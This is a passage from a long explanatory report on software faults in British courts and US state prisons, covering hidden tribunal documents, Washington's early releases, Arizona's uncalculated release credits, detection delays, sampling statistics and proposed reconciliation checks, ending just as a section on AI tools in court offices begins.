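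That was a weak reason to stop, because nobody had looked closely at the other 500 flagged cases or at the earlier years, and staff cannot correct a file if they don't know that anything is missing. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that it made no sense to infer from such a limited set of cases that the faults had done no harm. HMCTS had been more thorough with the criminal courts' undelivered notifications, reviewing all 3,011.

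HMCTS also stopped looking for harmed cases while the fault was still active, about ten months before it applied the final fix in January 2025. New cases could therefore have been harmed after the search ended.

### The decision not to tell judges or lawyers

HMCTS managers decided not to tell judges and lawyers about the fault. They thought doing so would be "more likely to cause more harm than good", in the words of the leaked report.

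That view has some merit. An announcement might have alarmed many thousands of people whose cases the fault had not affected, and some would have asked an already busy tribunal to reopen sound decisions.

HMCTS could have told judges about the fault without telling the public. A judge who knew could have begun each hearing by reading out the list of documents and asking whether any were missing, which takes a minute or two. Managers were relying on people in the courtroom to notice missing documents, but did not tell them about the fault, so they had no particular reason to check.

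Alex Chalk, the justice secretary when HMCTS made its first check, told the BBC that nobody had brought the software fault to his attention. HMCTS also did not report the fault to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, because it judged the impact too low to meet the reporting threshold.

Sackman defended the existing procedure, saying that HMCTS follows established rules on when to tell judges and lawyers about technical problems. But ministers had asked for stronger rules, including new criteria for when to inform people affected by a fault.

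### The whistleblower's complaint

One HMCTS employee made a formal whistleblowing complaint. A senior IT professional from the Prison Service, a separate body within the same ministry, led the investigation. The investigators interviewed 15 witnesses, including software engineers and developers, and read incident logs and diary entries.

The investigators finished in November 2024, while the fault was still active. They found "large scale" data breaches that HMCTS should have dealt with "as soon as they were known". They concluded that the full extent of the damage and its effect on the outcome of cases were unknown because HMCTS had never investigated comprehensively. They also said people were still reporting data losses from the system.

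When the BBC published the story nine months later, HMCTS said its internal investigation had found "no evidence that any case outcomes were affected". This may have been accurate, but investigators from its own ministry had already warned that HMCTS had not searched widely enough to know whether outcomes were affected.

The government has not published the report, so its findings are public only through the BBC's account. Sackman said that the ministry does not publish internal personnel and whistleblowing reports. Some of the BBC's anonymous sources went further than the investigators and described a "culture of cover-ups". They compared the affair to the Post Office scandal, in which managers defended a faulty accounting system, Horizon, while branch operators went to prison because of its errors. The secrecy is comparable, but the known harm from the court software is far smaller.

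The Bar Council, which represents barristers, called for an urgent and comprehensive investigation and an audit of all the ministry's IT systems. Its chair, Barbara Mills, said that if a bug in a health service system had given people the wrong diagnosis, someone would have fixed it immediately.

### The check of 700,000 cases

HMCTS expanded its checks after the BBC's story. Sackman (2025) told Parliament on 21 October, in an answer titled *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal*, that HMCTS was using new digital tools to analyse the whole affected period, which covered about 700,000 cases.

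In the first phase, HMCTS reviewed a sample of 455 potentially affected cases. A judge confirmed that one of them lacked a document that could have affected the outcome. HMCTS told the parties that they could ask the tribunal to set aside (cancel) the decision and hear the case again.

In August, HMCTS told the BBC that parties and judges "always had access to the documents they needed". The October finding shows that this was untrue in at least one case.

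The Independent's *Hundreds of thousands of benefit cases to be checked for errors* applied the rate of one in 455 to all 700,000 cases to get about 1,500. That estimate is almost certainly far too high, because HMCTS had drawn the 455 from cases that already looked suspicious.

Sackman promised that when the work ended, Goodwin would write to the Justice Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the ministry, with the total number of affected cases, the parties contacted and the results. The committee published his first letter, *Correspondence from Nick Goodwin, Chief Executive of HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2025), on 11 November. That evening BBC Radio 4 broadcast Harte and Navanayagam's documentary on the fault, *The IT bug that's caused chaos in the courts* (2025), which reported that HMCTS had by then checked hundreds of thousands of benefit and child support appeals. The committee replied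 three days later in *Correspondence to Nick Goodwin, Chief Executive of HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2025). Goodwin's second letter is dated 1 December 2025 and his third 19 March 2026.

The July 2026 annual report put the share of affected cases at 0.002%. In it, HMCTS said it had contacted the parties and offered them the chance to have the decision set aside and the appeal reheard. It said it had also fixed the software and added stronger monitoring and alerts.

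The report does not give the number of affected cases or the total used to calculate the 0.002%. The figure would mean about 14 cases if the total was the 700,000, and could mean more if it was every case in Core Case Data. The first sample of 455 suspicious cases is already 0.065% of 700,000, so either "affected" has a narrow meaning or the total is very large. HMCTS most likely counted only the cases where a missing document might have mattered.

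Even by the higher estimates, few people seem to have lost a case because documents were hidden. The remedy came late for those who did, and someone who lost a benefit appeal in 2021 could have waited four years or more to learn that the judge had not seen all the evidence.

The annual report lists the fault among the main issues of 2025-26, although HMCTS had finished fixing it before that year began. During the year, the public found out about the fault and HMCTS investigated it properly. In the report, Goodwin judged that none of the year's issues was a significant control failure. The government's internal auditors gave HMCTS an overall opinion of "limited", partly because that year's audits concentrated on areas that managers already thought risky.

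### Who would notice a missing document

HMCTS's main defence was that judges do not depend on the database alone. At hearings they work from a bundle, a set of relevant documents that one side prepares. In child protection cases, lawyers for the local authority usually prepare it, and the judge decides the case on what it contains. In benefit cases, the body that made the original decision, such as the Department for Work and Pensions, prepares the bundle, and the claimant can add to it. HMCTS told the Law Gazette that even if a document were left out, it "would be picked up in the hearing".

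In child protection cases, the main parties all have publicly funded lawyers, so several people have a reason to notice a document missing from the case file. Pink Tape's *Court Service Cover Up?* (2025), a post on a family law barrister's blog, explains that the lawyers compile the bundle of documents, check that the judge has it, direct the judge to the key documents, and look for signs in the written decision that the judge read them. The barrister doubted that missing documents had caused many miscarriages of justice, but saw a greater risk in urgent hearings and in cases where someone has no lawyer.

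Many benefit claimants have no lawyer, and the department whose decision they are challenging prepares the bundle. The department cannot include a doctor's letter it never received. If the claimant later sends the letter to the tribunal and the database hides it, the claimant will assume the judge has read it, and the judge will have no reason to ask about it. A claimant who mentions the letter at a hearing may reveal the problem, but the tribunal decides some appeals without a hearing.

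The tribunal's staff were unlikely to catch many of these gaps. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, found that the number of appeals, 160,423 in 2019-20, made it impractical for caseworkers to check every file for missing information. The report mainly concerned evidence that nobody had supplied, but the same lack of time would have kept caseworkers from looking for hidden documents.

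So HMCTS's defence is weakest for the tribunal where the fault was worst. The case that a judge confirmed in October 2025 came from that tribunal.

### More than 4,000 family court documents

The BBC also reported a separate fault in the family courts. Its sources said that more than 4,000 documents had gone missing from hundreds of public family law cases, in which a local authority may ask to take a child into care. HMCTS discovered the fault in 2023, but it may have existed for some years before. The BBC understood that HMCTS had since fixed it but had not investigated whether it changed the outcome of any case.

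The ministry did not answer when the BBC asked whether any emergency child protection cases were among the affected cases. HMCTS declined to comment further, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts service accused of taking “several years” to react to IT bug*.

Sackman said in the September answer that HMCTS had so far found no effect on judges' decisions in civil or family cases. The answer was about Core Case Data in general and did not mention the 4,000 documents. Sackman also relied on the bundles that local authorities send directly to the court. These probably protected most families, for the reasons the Pink Tape barrister gives. But bundles are a weaker safeguard in an emergency, when a court may have to decide within hours whether to remove a child and the lawyers have little time to check what the judge has.

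The figure of 4,000 comes from anonymous sources, and no official has confirmed it. It refers to missing documents, not harmed families, and a missing document may be anything from a duplicate or covering letter to a social worker's only statement.

### Faults that reached people as letters

Two later faults in HMCTS's civil and tribunal services lasted weeks rather than years. In one, the online service for money claims began adding the full court fee to some judgments in September 2025, even where the court had waived the fee because the person could not afford it. HMCTS fixed the software in October, corrected the affected cases and paid any refunds due. Fewer than 5% of the service's judgments were affected.

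In November 2025 a defect stopped the immigration tribunal's system from processing applications for help with fees. The system treated some people who should not have had to pay as if they had failed to pay, and the tribunal may have wrongly struck out (ended) up to 95 appeals. HMCTS reinstated them all and improved its checks before releasing new software.

People could see the effects of both faults, because a wrong fee on a judgment or the loss of an appeal gives someone a reason to complain. But a claimant whose evidence was hidden got an ordinary decision with no sign of a software fault.

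Paper files had the same weakness. The Pink Tape barrister recalls witness bundles that disappeared after the court had signed for them, and says this still happens. Emailed documents still fail to reach judges because too few staff check the inbox. A fair test of Core Case Data would compare its losses with those of paper, but the ministry holds no central data on lost filings or document handling errors even for the County Court, which hears most civil claims. Sackman (2026) confirmed this in *County Courts*, a reply to a question an MP asked in April 2026, and said that moving civil claims to digital processes was reducing the risk of error.

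## Washington and Arizona: prison software that miscalculated release dates

This section covers state prison software because it turns a judge's sentence into a release date. In most of the earlier cases, a record was wrong, late or missing. Washington State's prison software had the right facts about each sentence but consistently applied a wrong rule to them for about 13 years. Arizona's software had no rule for a new law that shortened some sentences.

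### Half of a court ruling

Prisoners in Washington can shorten their sentences by behaving well and joining work or education programmes. For most crimes this credit, often called good time, can cover up to a third of the sentence. People also earn it in county jail before sentencing. Some sentences include an enhancement, which is an extra term for using a gun, for example. Enhancements earn no credit, so prisoners serve them in full. The rest of the sentence is called the base sentence.

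Until 2002 Washington's Department of Corrections counted the days a prisoner had already spent in jail towards the sentence enhancement, and so gave no credit for good time earned there. On 3 July 2002, in *In re King*, the state Supreme Court ruled that this was unjust. The prisoner who brought the case had earned 57 days of good time during 287 days in a county jail. The court told the department to start the enhancement when a prisoner entered state custody and to count the jail time towards the base sentence.

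The Washington Governor's Office's *Investigative Report* (2016), by two former federal prosecutors, gives the fullest account of what followed. On the day of the ruling, a state lawyer warned the department that its computer probably could not handle the new rule and staff might have to recalculate hundreds or thousands of sentences individually. Three weeks later the records manager asked for a programming change. The new program followed only half of the ruling. It credited jail good time to the base sentence but still counted the jail days themselves towards the enhancement.

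The investigators thought the change was probably complete by March 2003. The Washington Department of Corrections' *Information Technology OMNI Timeline* (2016) dates it to early July 2002, which is hard to believe because the records manager did not ask for it until 25 July.

### One sentence, calculated twice

The investigators worked through a case with a base sentence of 1,490 days plus an enhancement. The prisoner had spent 138 days in jail and earned 69 days of good time there.

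| Days | Correct | As programmed |
|---|---|---|
| Base sentence | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| Subtract good time earned in jail | 69 | 69 |
| Subtract days served in jail | 138 | 0 |
| Remainder | 1,283 | 1,421 |
| Prison credit (a third of the remainder) | 427.7 | 473.7 |
| Total credit, jail and prison | 496.7 | 542.7 |

The correct total is a third of 1,490, which is the legal limit. The program's total is 46 days higher, so the prisoner would leave 46 days early. The program subtracted the 138 jail days from the enhancement, which shortened the time left to serve by the same amount as the correct method would. But it also gave a prison discount on those 138 days, which the prisoner had already served in jail, and a third of 138 is 46.

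At the one-third rate, the error was always a third of the time spent in jail, however long the sentence. In the Northwest News Network's *Shopper's Guide Explanation To Washington Prison Release Error* (2016), Dan Pacholke, who then ran the department, compared the error to using two shop coupons in the wrong order. A percentage discount is worth more on the full price than after a fixed amount has been taken off.

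Checks that catch other errors would have missed this one. When the department replaced its old system with one called OMNI in August 2008, it carried over the wrong formula. Running the two systems side by side would have shown them in agreement, and a clerk working out a date by hand would have used the same formula and got the same wrong date. To find the error, someone had to go back to the law and check whether the total credit exceeded a third of the base sentence.

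That takes effort in a state whose sentencing rules change often. According to the Northwest News Network's *Hash Marks On Cell Wall Don't Cut It* (2016), the department tracked the changes in a spreadsheet of more than 3,000 lines and 60 columns.

### The victim's family does the sum

Curtis Robinson was serving 18 months for a stabbing, made up of six months for the assault and a 12-month enhancement for using a deadly weapon. OMNI gave a release date of 5 February 2013. In early December 2012 the victim's father called Steve Eckstrom, who ran the department's services for victims. The family had done their own calculation and thought OMNI's date was far too early. Eckstrom also calculated the date himself and agreed.

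The emails in Downey, Stigall and Larson's *Should DOC reprogram OMNI to run jail time off base* (2012) show how the department responded. Ronda Larson, an assistant attorney general who advised the department, worked out that OMNI had given Robinson 106 days of credit on a base sentence of 183 days, when the law allowed 60. She told Wendy Stigall, the records manager, to correct his release date by hand, and wrote that the department would lose the lawsuit if he got out early and killed the victim. Staff pushed the date back 45 days, a third of his 134 days in jail, to 22 March.

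Larson advised that everyone else could wait for new software. She wrote that the department had been releasing people early for a decade and that "a few more months" would make little difference. She also thought the matter was less urgent because the department had found the problem itself, though in fact a victim's family had found it, and because no court was forcing the department to act.

Larson believed that the error affected only prisoners with short base sentences. By 26 December Stigall had noticed that the length of the base sentence made no difference, and on 3 January she received a list of 2,786 prisoners whose sentences included enhancements or mandatory terms. Recalculating them all would have been a big job, since a complicated sentence could take hours. But a simple one took five to ten minutes, and only 25 of the prisoners were due out in January, 23 in February and 31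 in March. The investigators concluded that staff should have checked each month's releases by hand until the software was fixed, an option Stigall told them she had not considered.

### Sixteen postponements

Stigall requested the repair on 27 December 2012 and marked it "ASAP". The IT staff estimated that it would take 20 hours of programming and 16 of testing. They scheduled it for September 2013, then postponed it 16 times. David Dunnington, the manager who made most of those decisions, told the investigators that priority went to whichever analyst shouted loudest, but he could not explain the decisions and had not recorded his reasons.

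Several people thought someone else was handling the problem. Eckstrom assumed the repair was finished. Stigall had told her supervisor and raised it at management meetings, and she thought senior managers had put other work first. Those managers later remembered little or nothing about it. In 2013 and again in 2015, IT staff recorded the repair as complete when it was not. They said afterwards that they had meant to close a different item.

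The department's labels also made it easy to rank a wrong rule too low. Its IT staff called a fault a "defect" if the software failed to meet its requirements. If the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong, they called the correction an "enhancement", a milder label unrelated to sentencing enhancements.

In February 2014 Dunnington lowered the repair's rating from "serious impact" to "moderate impact". He told the investigators that a new policy gave every enhancement the lower rating, but the only support they found for this was a draft. Another sentencing correction was logged nine days after this one and was also classed as an enhancement. It kept its higher rating and went live in March 2014.

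The programmer, Mark Ardiel, worked for Sierra-Cedar, the contractor that prisoners in Shelby County later sued. Starting in late 2013, he spent 80 to 100 hours on the repair and then moved to other tasks. When he was on leave for part of 2015, nobody at the department asked Sierra-Cedar for a substitute.

On 2 November 2015 Stigall told the new head of IT, Ira Feuer, that a request about release dates had been waiting for about three years. Work resumed the next day, and Ardiel spent about 307 hours on it. The department's leaders learned of the early releases on 15 December, Governor Jay Inslee on the 17th and the public on the 22nd. On 18 December the department ordered staff to check affected sentences by hand before releasing anyone, a check they could have done three years earlier. The corrected software went live on 12 January 2016.

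### How many people left early

Inslee announced that the department had released more than 3,000 people early, but the true number is probably somewhat lower. The investigators counted up to 2,176 early releases before mid-December 2011. The department estimated that a quarter of these might not have been early, for example because some prisoners had lost credit for bad behaviour. Another 1,137 people left early over the next four years. Excluding the doubtful quarter, the total is about 2,750.

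The Washington Department of Corrections' *Sentencing Calculation Error 2015* gives final figures for the last four years of the error. Staff reviewed 1,530 releases and found that 399 of those people had never owed any time. Release dates were wrong by 59 days on average. Of the people who had left early, 1,015 did not have to return because another court ruling counted their days in the community towards their sentences. The department had to send the other 116 back to prison, and 30 of them faced allegations of crimes during the time they should have been there.

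Prisoners released early by mistake killed two people in 2015, according to TVW's *Gov. Jay Inslee releases investigation report into DOC sentencing error* (2016). The charges listed in the Washington State Senate's *Senate Law and Justice Committee Hearing Transcripts* (2016) include first-degree murder and vehicular homicide.

Pacholke and Larson resigned in February 2016, and Inslee later announced another resignation and two demotions. The investigators recommended that staff calculate dates by hand whenever they find an error in sentence calculations, and that the people who use the software, not the IT staff, decide which repairs come first. The investigators found no evidence that Inslee had known of the problem before December 2015. Inslee had hired them, however, and the Republican majority in the state Senate ran its own inquiry. That inquiry blamed both prison executives and the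 governor's office, according to Washington Senate Republicans' *Senate investigates early release of thousands of inmates*. Inslee's office replied that the Senate had found nothing new.

### Arizona's law that the software could not apply

Most Arizona prisoners who can earn release credits get one day for every six they serve. Senate Bill 1310, which took effect in June 2019, raised this to three days for every seven served for some people convicted of possessing or using drugs. They must have no violent or aggravated felony on their record and complete drug treatment or another major course in prison. On a sentence of 1,000 days, this moves release from about day 857 to day 700. The law was retroactive, so some prisoners qualified for release as soon as the governor signed it, according to KJZZ's *Formerly Incarcerated People Say Arizona's Early Release Bill Had Unintended Consequences*.

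In November 2019 Arizona's prisons switched to new software called ACIS, but nobody had programmed it to apply the law. In February 2021 the Phoenix radio station KJZZ reported that, according to whistleblowers in the department, hundreds of people were still in prison past their release dates and managers had known of the problem since 2019. Gizmodo's *Software Bug Keeps Arizona Prisoners Behind Bars* (2021) reported that staff were trying to work out the credits by hand.

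The department admitted that ACIS did not calculate release dates under the new law but denied that it had held anyone too long, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Hundreds of Arizona Inmates Imprisoned Past Their Release Dates, According to Whistleblowers*. The two sides may have been counting different things. StateScoop's *Software glitch keeps Arizona inmates eligible for release behind bars* reports that the department had identified 733 people who were eligible but not enrolled. A prisoner who is never enrolled in a course never earns the extra credit, so officially the release date has not passed.

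The Arizona Auditor General's *Performance Audit and Sunset Review* (2021) confirmed the software problem but not the number of people held. It found that the department still relied on manual work to identify people who qualified, which took more staff time and increased the risk of errors. It also found that 313 of about 1,200 people had left late for a separate programme that moves prisoners into the community three months early. Those delays are not evidence for the whistleblowers' claim, because the auditors attributed the cases they examined to slow staff reviews and other factors.

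The department had promised to automate the drug credits by November 2022. It then prioritised the other programme and moved the date to May 2023, according to the Arizona Auditor General's *Initial Followup of Report 21-119* (2022).

In 2023 the auditors began a yearly check of release dates. They found one late release among 123 in the first year and one among 80 in the second, both because staff had misapplied an eligibility requirement. In its reply to the first review, the Arizona Department of Corrections (2023) promised training. The drug credit law already exempted these prisoners from a literacy requirement, and the department said it would add that exemption to its written rules.

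The Arizona Auditor General's *Annual Compliance Review of Specific Statutory and Policy Requirements* (2025) found that the automated process was working. All 31 releases in the sample were correct, including nine under the drug law. Nine is a small number, but it would have been enough to reveal a rule that ACIS applied wrongly to everyone.

The remaining weakness was missing data. From September 2023 to February 2025, the department did not enter records of prisoners' college-level courses in ACIS. Completing a course can qualify someone for the larger credit, so even a correct formula could have given a release date that was too late. A new state oversight office took over the yearly review in September 2025, and the auditors planned to follow up on their recommendations in summer 2026.

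None of the yearly checks covered the law's first two years, when the whistleblowers said hundreds of people were being held too long. Their figure has been neither confirmed nor disproved.

### Who has a reason to complain

The investigators in Washington found no sign of a complaint in the ten years before the father's call. Like the people in England and Wales who went without a tag, those released early had no reason to complain, and most victims would not think to calculate the credits themselves. In Arizona, where prisoners were held too long and had reason to object, the problem became public less than two years after the law took effect.

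Futurism's *These people are literally trapped* reports that, according to staff, help went only to "squeaky wheels" or to prisoners with advocates outside. Prisoners also had to know that the new law covered them.

Stigall wrote in December 2012 that correcting dates in the prisoners' favour was "always a lot easier". The following summer, after Washington legislators changed the rules on jail credit, she oversaw an audit of jail good time on all sentences. The department set a deadline of 1 September so that anyone who qualified could leave on the earliest possible date and the state could make its projected savings. Stigall's six pages of instructions did not mention the *King* error, although her request to repair it had been waiting since December. Staff could have corrected the error in each affected sentence during the same audit.

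## How the errors were found, and how long it took

Detection lag is the time from when an error first occurred to when someone first noticed it, even if that person's employer took years to accept that the error existed. The table compares the lag for eight of the faults described so far.

| Fault | Who noticed first | Detection lag | Automatic check at the time | Did officials tell the people affected? |
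|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alameda County: arrests on recalled warrants | People arrested, and their public defenders | Under a month | None known | No general notice known |
| Shelby County: late releases | Prisoners and their families | Days | None known | By postcard in 2021, after the settlement |
| North Carolina pilot counties: arrests on dead warrants | A driver who was carrying release papers | About three weeks | None known for warrants | No general notice known |
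| Mecklenburg County: late releases | Prisoners and court officials | Days | Daily failure report, from the fifth day | No general notice known |
| England and Wales: undelivered notifications | A court clerk | About 15 months | Yes, but it counted messages sent | Not known |
| British tribunals: hidden documents | IT staff | Disputed: staff warned from 2019, but HMCTS dates its discovery to 2023 | None that caught it | Yes, from October 2025 |
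| Washington: early releases | A victim's family | About ten years | None | Not until December 2015 |
| Arizona: release credits not applied | Prison staff | Months at most | None | No general notice known |

No auditor, journalist or automatic check was the first to find any of these faults. Staff already knew about the ones that the BBC and the Phoenix radio station KJZZ made public, and Arizona's auditors became involved later.

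### Do wrongful arrests come to light sooner?

A simple explanation for the differences is that people complain when an error jails them, but not about a missing message they weren't expecting or a document they assume the judge has read. Most of the table fits this explanation. The faults that put people in jail, or kept them there, came to light within weeks in Alameda, Shelby and North Carolina. The undelivered notifications took more than a year to come to light, and Washington's early releases took ten years.

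The real gap is probably wider than the table shows, because the table cannot include silent errors that nobody has noticed yet.

Individual warrants fit this pattern less well. When a recalled warrant still shows as active, the error, like a hidden document, can go unnoticed until an officer runs the name. In North Carolina, Allen Sifford's warrant stayed active for nine months after a court dismissed the charge, and in Shelby County deputies jailed Scott Turnage on an order that had expired 17 months earlier. Alameda's fault surfaced within a month, probably because a large court recalls many warrants and some of the people named in them soon met the police. In a county that recalls five warrants a month, the same fault might go unnoticed for a year.

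Being in jail doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to a complaint, either. *Deason Center Attorneys Secure $1.5M For Overdetained Texans*, published by SMU, whose lawyers helped bring the case, describes a settlement shared by 102 people in Smith County, Texas. The jail had held them past the end of their sentences, some for weeks. The prisoners and their families knew about the delays, but the Texas Jail Project, a group that visits people in jail, discovered the pattern. In North Carolina, Kevin Spruill persuaded an officer to report the mistake but was shackled on the same warrant four days later.

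The hidden tribunal documents are a different kind of exception. Claimants could not see the fault, as the explanation predicts, but IT staff were warning about the software from 2019, so the long delay came after somebody had noticed the problem.

An error comes to light when someone who knows what the record should contain sees the record or its effects. Defendants are good at this because they heard the judge recall the warrant. The father in Washington knew the sentence and did the arithmetic, and the clerk in Wales knew that a notification should have arrived. Whether anyone then corrects the error depends on whether that person can reach someone with the power to act.

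### Why staff warnings took years to lead to decisions

Staff in Washington, Arizona and the British tribunals knew of a fault long before their employers dealt with it. In Washington, a request marked "ASAP" sat in a queue for three years while managers assumed that someone else was handling it.

HMCTS managers were also working to a tight deadline. According to the National Audit Office, HMCTS delayed many of its reform projects in 2021 without extending the overall timetable. By November 2022 it planned to finish 17 of them within six months. HMCTS counted a project as complete once the service worked well enough, even if parts of the original plan were missing, and its routine reports did not show all the outstanding work. The new service for benefit appeals was due for completion in November 2022, when, by HMCTS's own dates, the fault was hiding documents. Reports like these could easily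 omit a weakness known to the engineers, though the auditors did not examine this fault.

Some faults also had no obvious owner because they arose between systems. The tribunal fault was between the database and the separate services that used it, and the notification fault was between Common Platform and an email system. Sackman said that after the tribunal fault became public, ministers asked HMCTS to improve its "systematic handling of cross-cutting or architectural risks", which suggests they saw the same problem.

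Insiders gave the BBC a harsher explanation, that senior managers were reluctant to "acknowledge or face the reality" of the problem. Outsiders may find it hard to tell evasion from overwork. But the managers had been told in writing that the fault was "very likely" to affect outcomes before they gave it a low rating, so ignorance can't fully explain their decision.

The warnings also lacked numbers. An engineer could show that documents were disappearing from view, but not how many appeals had depended on a missing document. Managers wanted evidence of harm before paying for a search, but finding that evidence required the search.

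Outside pressure broke this circle more often than internal channels did. The whistleblowing investigation reported in November 2024, and HMCTS applied the final fix two months later. But it greatly expanded its search for harmed cases only after the BBC's story in August 2025. HMCTS, which has the equivalent of more than 16,300 full-time staff, closed six whistleblowing cases in 2025-26 (HMCTS, 2026). Staff may have had few concerns, or few of them may have used the formal route.

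### What one case in 455 can prove

When HMCTS did search more widely, it first reviewed 455 potentially affected tribunal cases and found one (0.22%) in which a missing document could have changed the outcome. Because this rate is based on a single case, chance has a large influence on it. Statisticians usually show this uncertainty with a 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

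The upper end is the rate, p, at which a sample of 455 would have a 2.5% chance of containing at most one affected case. The chance of none is (1 − p)⁴⁵⁵, and the chance of exactly one is 455p(1 − p)⁴⁵⁴. These add up to 2.5% when p is about 1.2%.

The lower end is the rate at which the sample would have only a 2.5% chance of including any affected cases. Solving 1 − (1 − p)⁴⁵⁵ = 0.025 gives about 0.006%, so the upper end is about 200 times the lower.

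The same method works for other samples in the earlier sections:

| Sample | Found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit tribunal, first check | 1 of 109 with a potentially significant impact | 0.9% | 0.02% to 5% |
| Benefit tribunal, 2025 check | 1 of 455 with a possible effect on the outcome | 0.22% | 0.006% to 1.2% |
| Prison releases, England and Wales | 14 of 386 too late | 3.6% | 2% to 6% |
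| Prison releases, England and Wales | 2 of 386 too early | 0.5% | 0.06% to 1.9% |
| Arizona releases under the drug law | 0 of 9 wrong | 0% | 0% to 34% |

These intervals assume that each sample was drawn at random from its group. If HMCTS chose its 109 tribunal cases at random from the 609 it had flagged, the result was consistent with anywhere from zero to about 25 further serious cases among the 500 it did not choose. All nine of the Arizona releases in the sample were correct, but the software could still have been getting one release in four wrong.

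The 0.22% rate comes from 455 cases that were already "potentially affected", in Sackman's words, so The Independent should not have multiplied it by all 700,000 cases to get about 1,500. It should be multiplied by the number of potentially affected cases in the full period, which the minister did not give. If that number were 10,000, to take an invented figure, the estimate would be 22 cases, with an interval from 1 to about 120.

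Even if the 455 had been a random draw from all 700,000, giving only the figure of 1,500 would have been misleading, because the interval would have run from about 40 to 8,500.

HMCTS later said that the fault affected 0.002% of cases, or one in 50,000. If a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so to show by sampling that the rate is below 0.002%, HMCTS would have to check about 150,000 cases and find no errors. That is too many to check by hand, so the figure presumably comes from software that searched the whole period and people who read what it flagged.

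That is a sensible method, but it treats every case the software did not flag as unaffected. HMCTS could test this by reading a random sample of a few thousand of those cases. The annual report's account of the fault mentions no such test.

### The missing baseline

None of these cases gives a true error rate for a court's software, which is the number of errors, found or not, divided by the number of occasions on which an error could have happened. Calculating a rate for Alameda's warrants would require more than its list of arrests. It would require the number of warrants that judges recalled in the same months and the number of those that wrongly stayed active, including warrants for people the police never encountered.

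The figure for undelivered notifications, about 0.8% of messages, comes closest to an overall error rate, but it covers only one kind of failure. A message counted as a success if it arrived, even if a clerk had entered the wrong sentence. Washington's count is also nearly complete, but it covers only the errors caused by one wrong formula.

To measure the rest, an auditor would have to start with hearing recordings or judges' signed orders, because an order that nobody entered leaves no trace in the software. The auditor would draw, say, 1,000 recalls at random from those records, look up each one on the screen that police use, and calculate the error rate as a share of the judges' decisions.

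HMCTS has done something similar for its statistics. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks the quality of official figures in the UK, describes a random sample of 7,000 Crown Court cases in 2024, half open and half closed. Staff compared each case's status in the management data with its status in the case management system, and every region met the 95% pass mark. About 300 cases did not match, but in some 70% of those the status had changed between the two readings. That leaves around 90 real mismatches, or 1.3% of the sample.

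A 95% pass mark is reasonable for statistics but would be far too low for warrants, because a court could leave 50 of 1,000 recalled warrants active and still pass.

A rate for the new software also means little without one for the system it replaced, and no court in these cases measured that before switching. Older methods failed too. Smith County's release process ran on paper. In the magistrates' courts, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the software that extracted figures from the older Libra system counted archived cases as open. Correcting this and other problems cut the reported number of open cases by about 80,000, or 20%. When asked about lost filings in the County Court, Sackman replied that the terms were too broad for a reliable answer.

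Even basic totals can be uncertain. HMCTS estimates that it under-reported the benefit tribunal's completed cases in Cardiff by about 6,000 over nine months, because its scheduling software and Core Case Data were not linked. It is also investigating a possible overcount of about 5,000 in the tribunal's open cases. Neither would change a total of 700,000 much, but either could distort a rate for one office or one month.

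Comparing known incidents before and after a launch tends to favor the old system, because people look harder for errors when the software is new, as Alameda's public defenders did. The comparison can also favor the new system, since its silent faults may go uncounted for years.

### Checks that would have caught the faults

The first check is a daily comparison of the court's active warrants with the list that police see. It would have caught changes that were correct in Odyssey but never reached the police, as happened in Alameda and North Carolina. Colorado's courts run such a comparison monthly, so an error could leave someone at risk of arrest for several weeks.

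Comparing the two lists would not have caught Alameda's half-finished recalls, because Odyssey still listed those warrants as active and the lists matched. Finding them requires searching Odyssey for cases with both a recall on the docket and an active warrant. If the clerk entered nothing, only the judge's notes or the recording of the hearing would show that the judge had recalled the warrant.

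Every morning, the jail can compare its roster with the court's release orders and list anyone whose cases are all closed or whose bond is paid. A second list should show everyone on the roster who has no open court case. It would have included Issacca Powell, whom Shelby County officials sent back to jail because Odyssey showed no case against him. Checking for people the court expects to be in custody who are not on the roster would catch some mistaken releases.

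Receiving systems need to confirm each message, so that the sender's staff can investigate any that isn't confirmed within, say, an hour. This would have exposed the undelivered notifications in the first week. However, confirmation proves only that a message was delivered. In August and September 2025, HMCTS staff sent emails about 93 family cases to the wrong address at Cafcass, the body that advises family courts on children's welfare, which delayed some hearings. The mailbox belonged to Cafcass, so a confirmation would have looked normal.

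If the courts told the tagging contractor each evening how many curfew orders they had made, the contractor could compare that number with the number it had received. This would reveal a missing order even if the system had never created a message for it, which a receipt cannot do.

The equivalent check for case files is a document count. Software compares the number of files stored for a case with the number listed in the case record, and flags any difference not explained by staff deliberately removing a document. If the tribunal fault worked as its description suggests, this check would have found hidden documents overnight, though not overwritten addresses or other data. Sending claimants a list of the documents on their file would let them check it against what they sent.

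None of these comparisons would have caught the error in Washington, where the formula itself was wrong. An automatic alert whenever total credit exceeded a third of the base sentence would have caught it.

Reports that list odd-looking records can catch errors nobody anticipated. Clerks using Common Platform had been typing some final results into a free-text box instead of choosing a code, so finished cases stayed open. HMCTS discovered this only when it looked up the longest-running cases to answer a Freedom of Information request. The Office for Statistics Regulation thought that monitoring those cases routinely would have been good practice. HMCTS later searched for old cases with no recent activity and for hearings listed on weekends or bank holidays. Its random sample could not have found the free-text errors, because the management data had accurately copied the wrong status from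 Common Platform.

Each of these checks produces false alarms. In HMCTS's sample, most mismatches came from timing, and a daily warrant comparison would have the same problem. Taking both lists at the same time, or ignoring differences that disappear by the next run, would remove most of these false alarms. Someone would still have to check the rest every day, as the clerks and magistrates in Mecklenburg did. In Alameda, that work would have fallen to a clerk who already had 12,000 files waiting.

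## AI tools in court offices: uses, errors so far and rules

Courts often try AI because of backlogs like Alameda's. HMCTS receives 8 million paper forms a year, and in 2025 the Ministry of Justice was considering whether AI could help process them, according to Legal Futures' *From dispute resolution to listing*. In Dallas County, Texas, people submit nearly 200,000 electronic "envelopes" a month, containing a total of 1.8 million pages.

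Only some of the tools court offices now use contain a large language model. Others turn speech into text or predict how long a trial will last, and some may sort messages by fixed rules without any AI. A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so one correction can fix it, but a language model can handle a hundred similar documents correctly and then write something false about the next one.

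### Checking electronic filings

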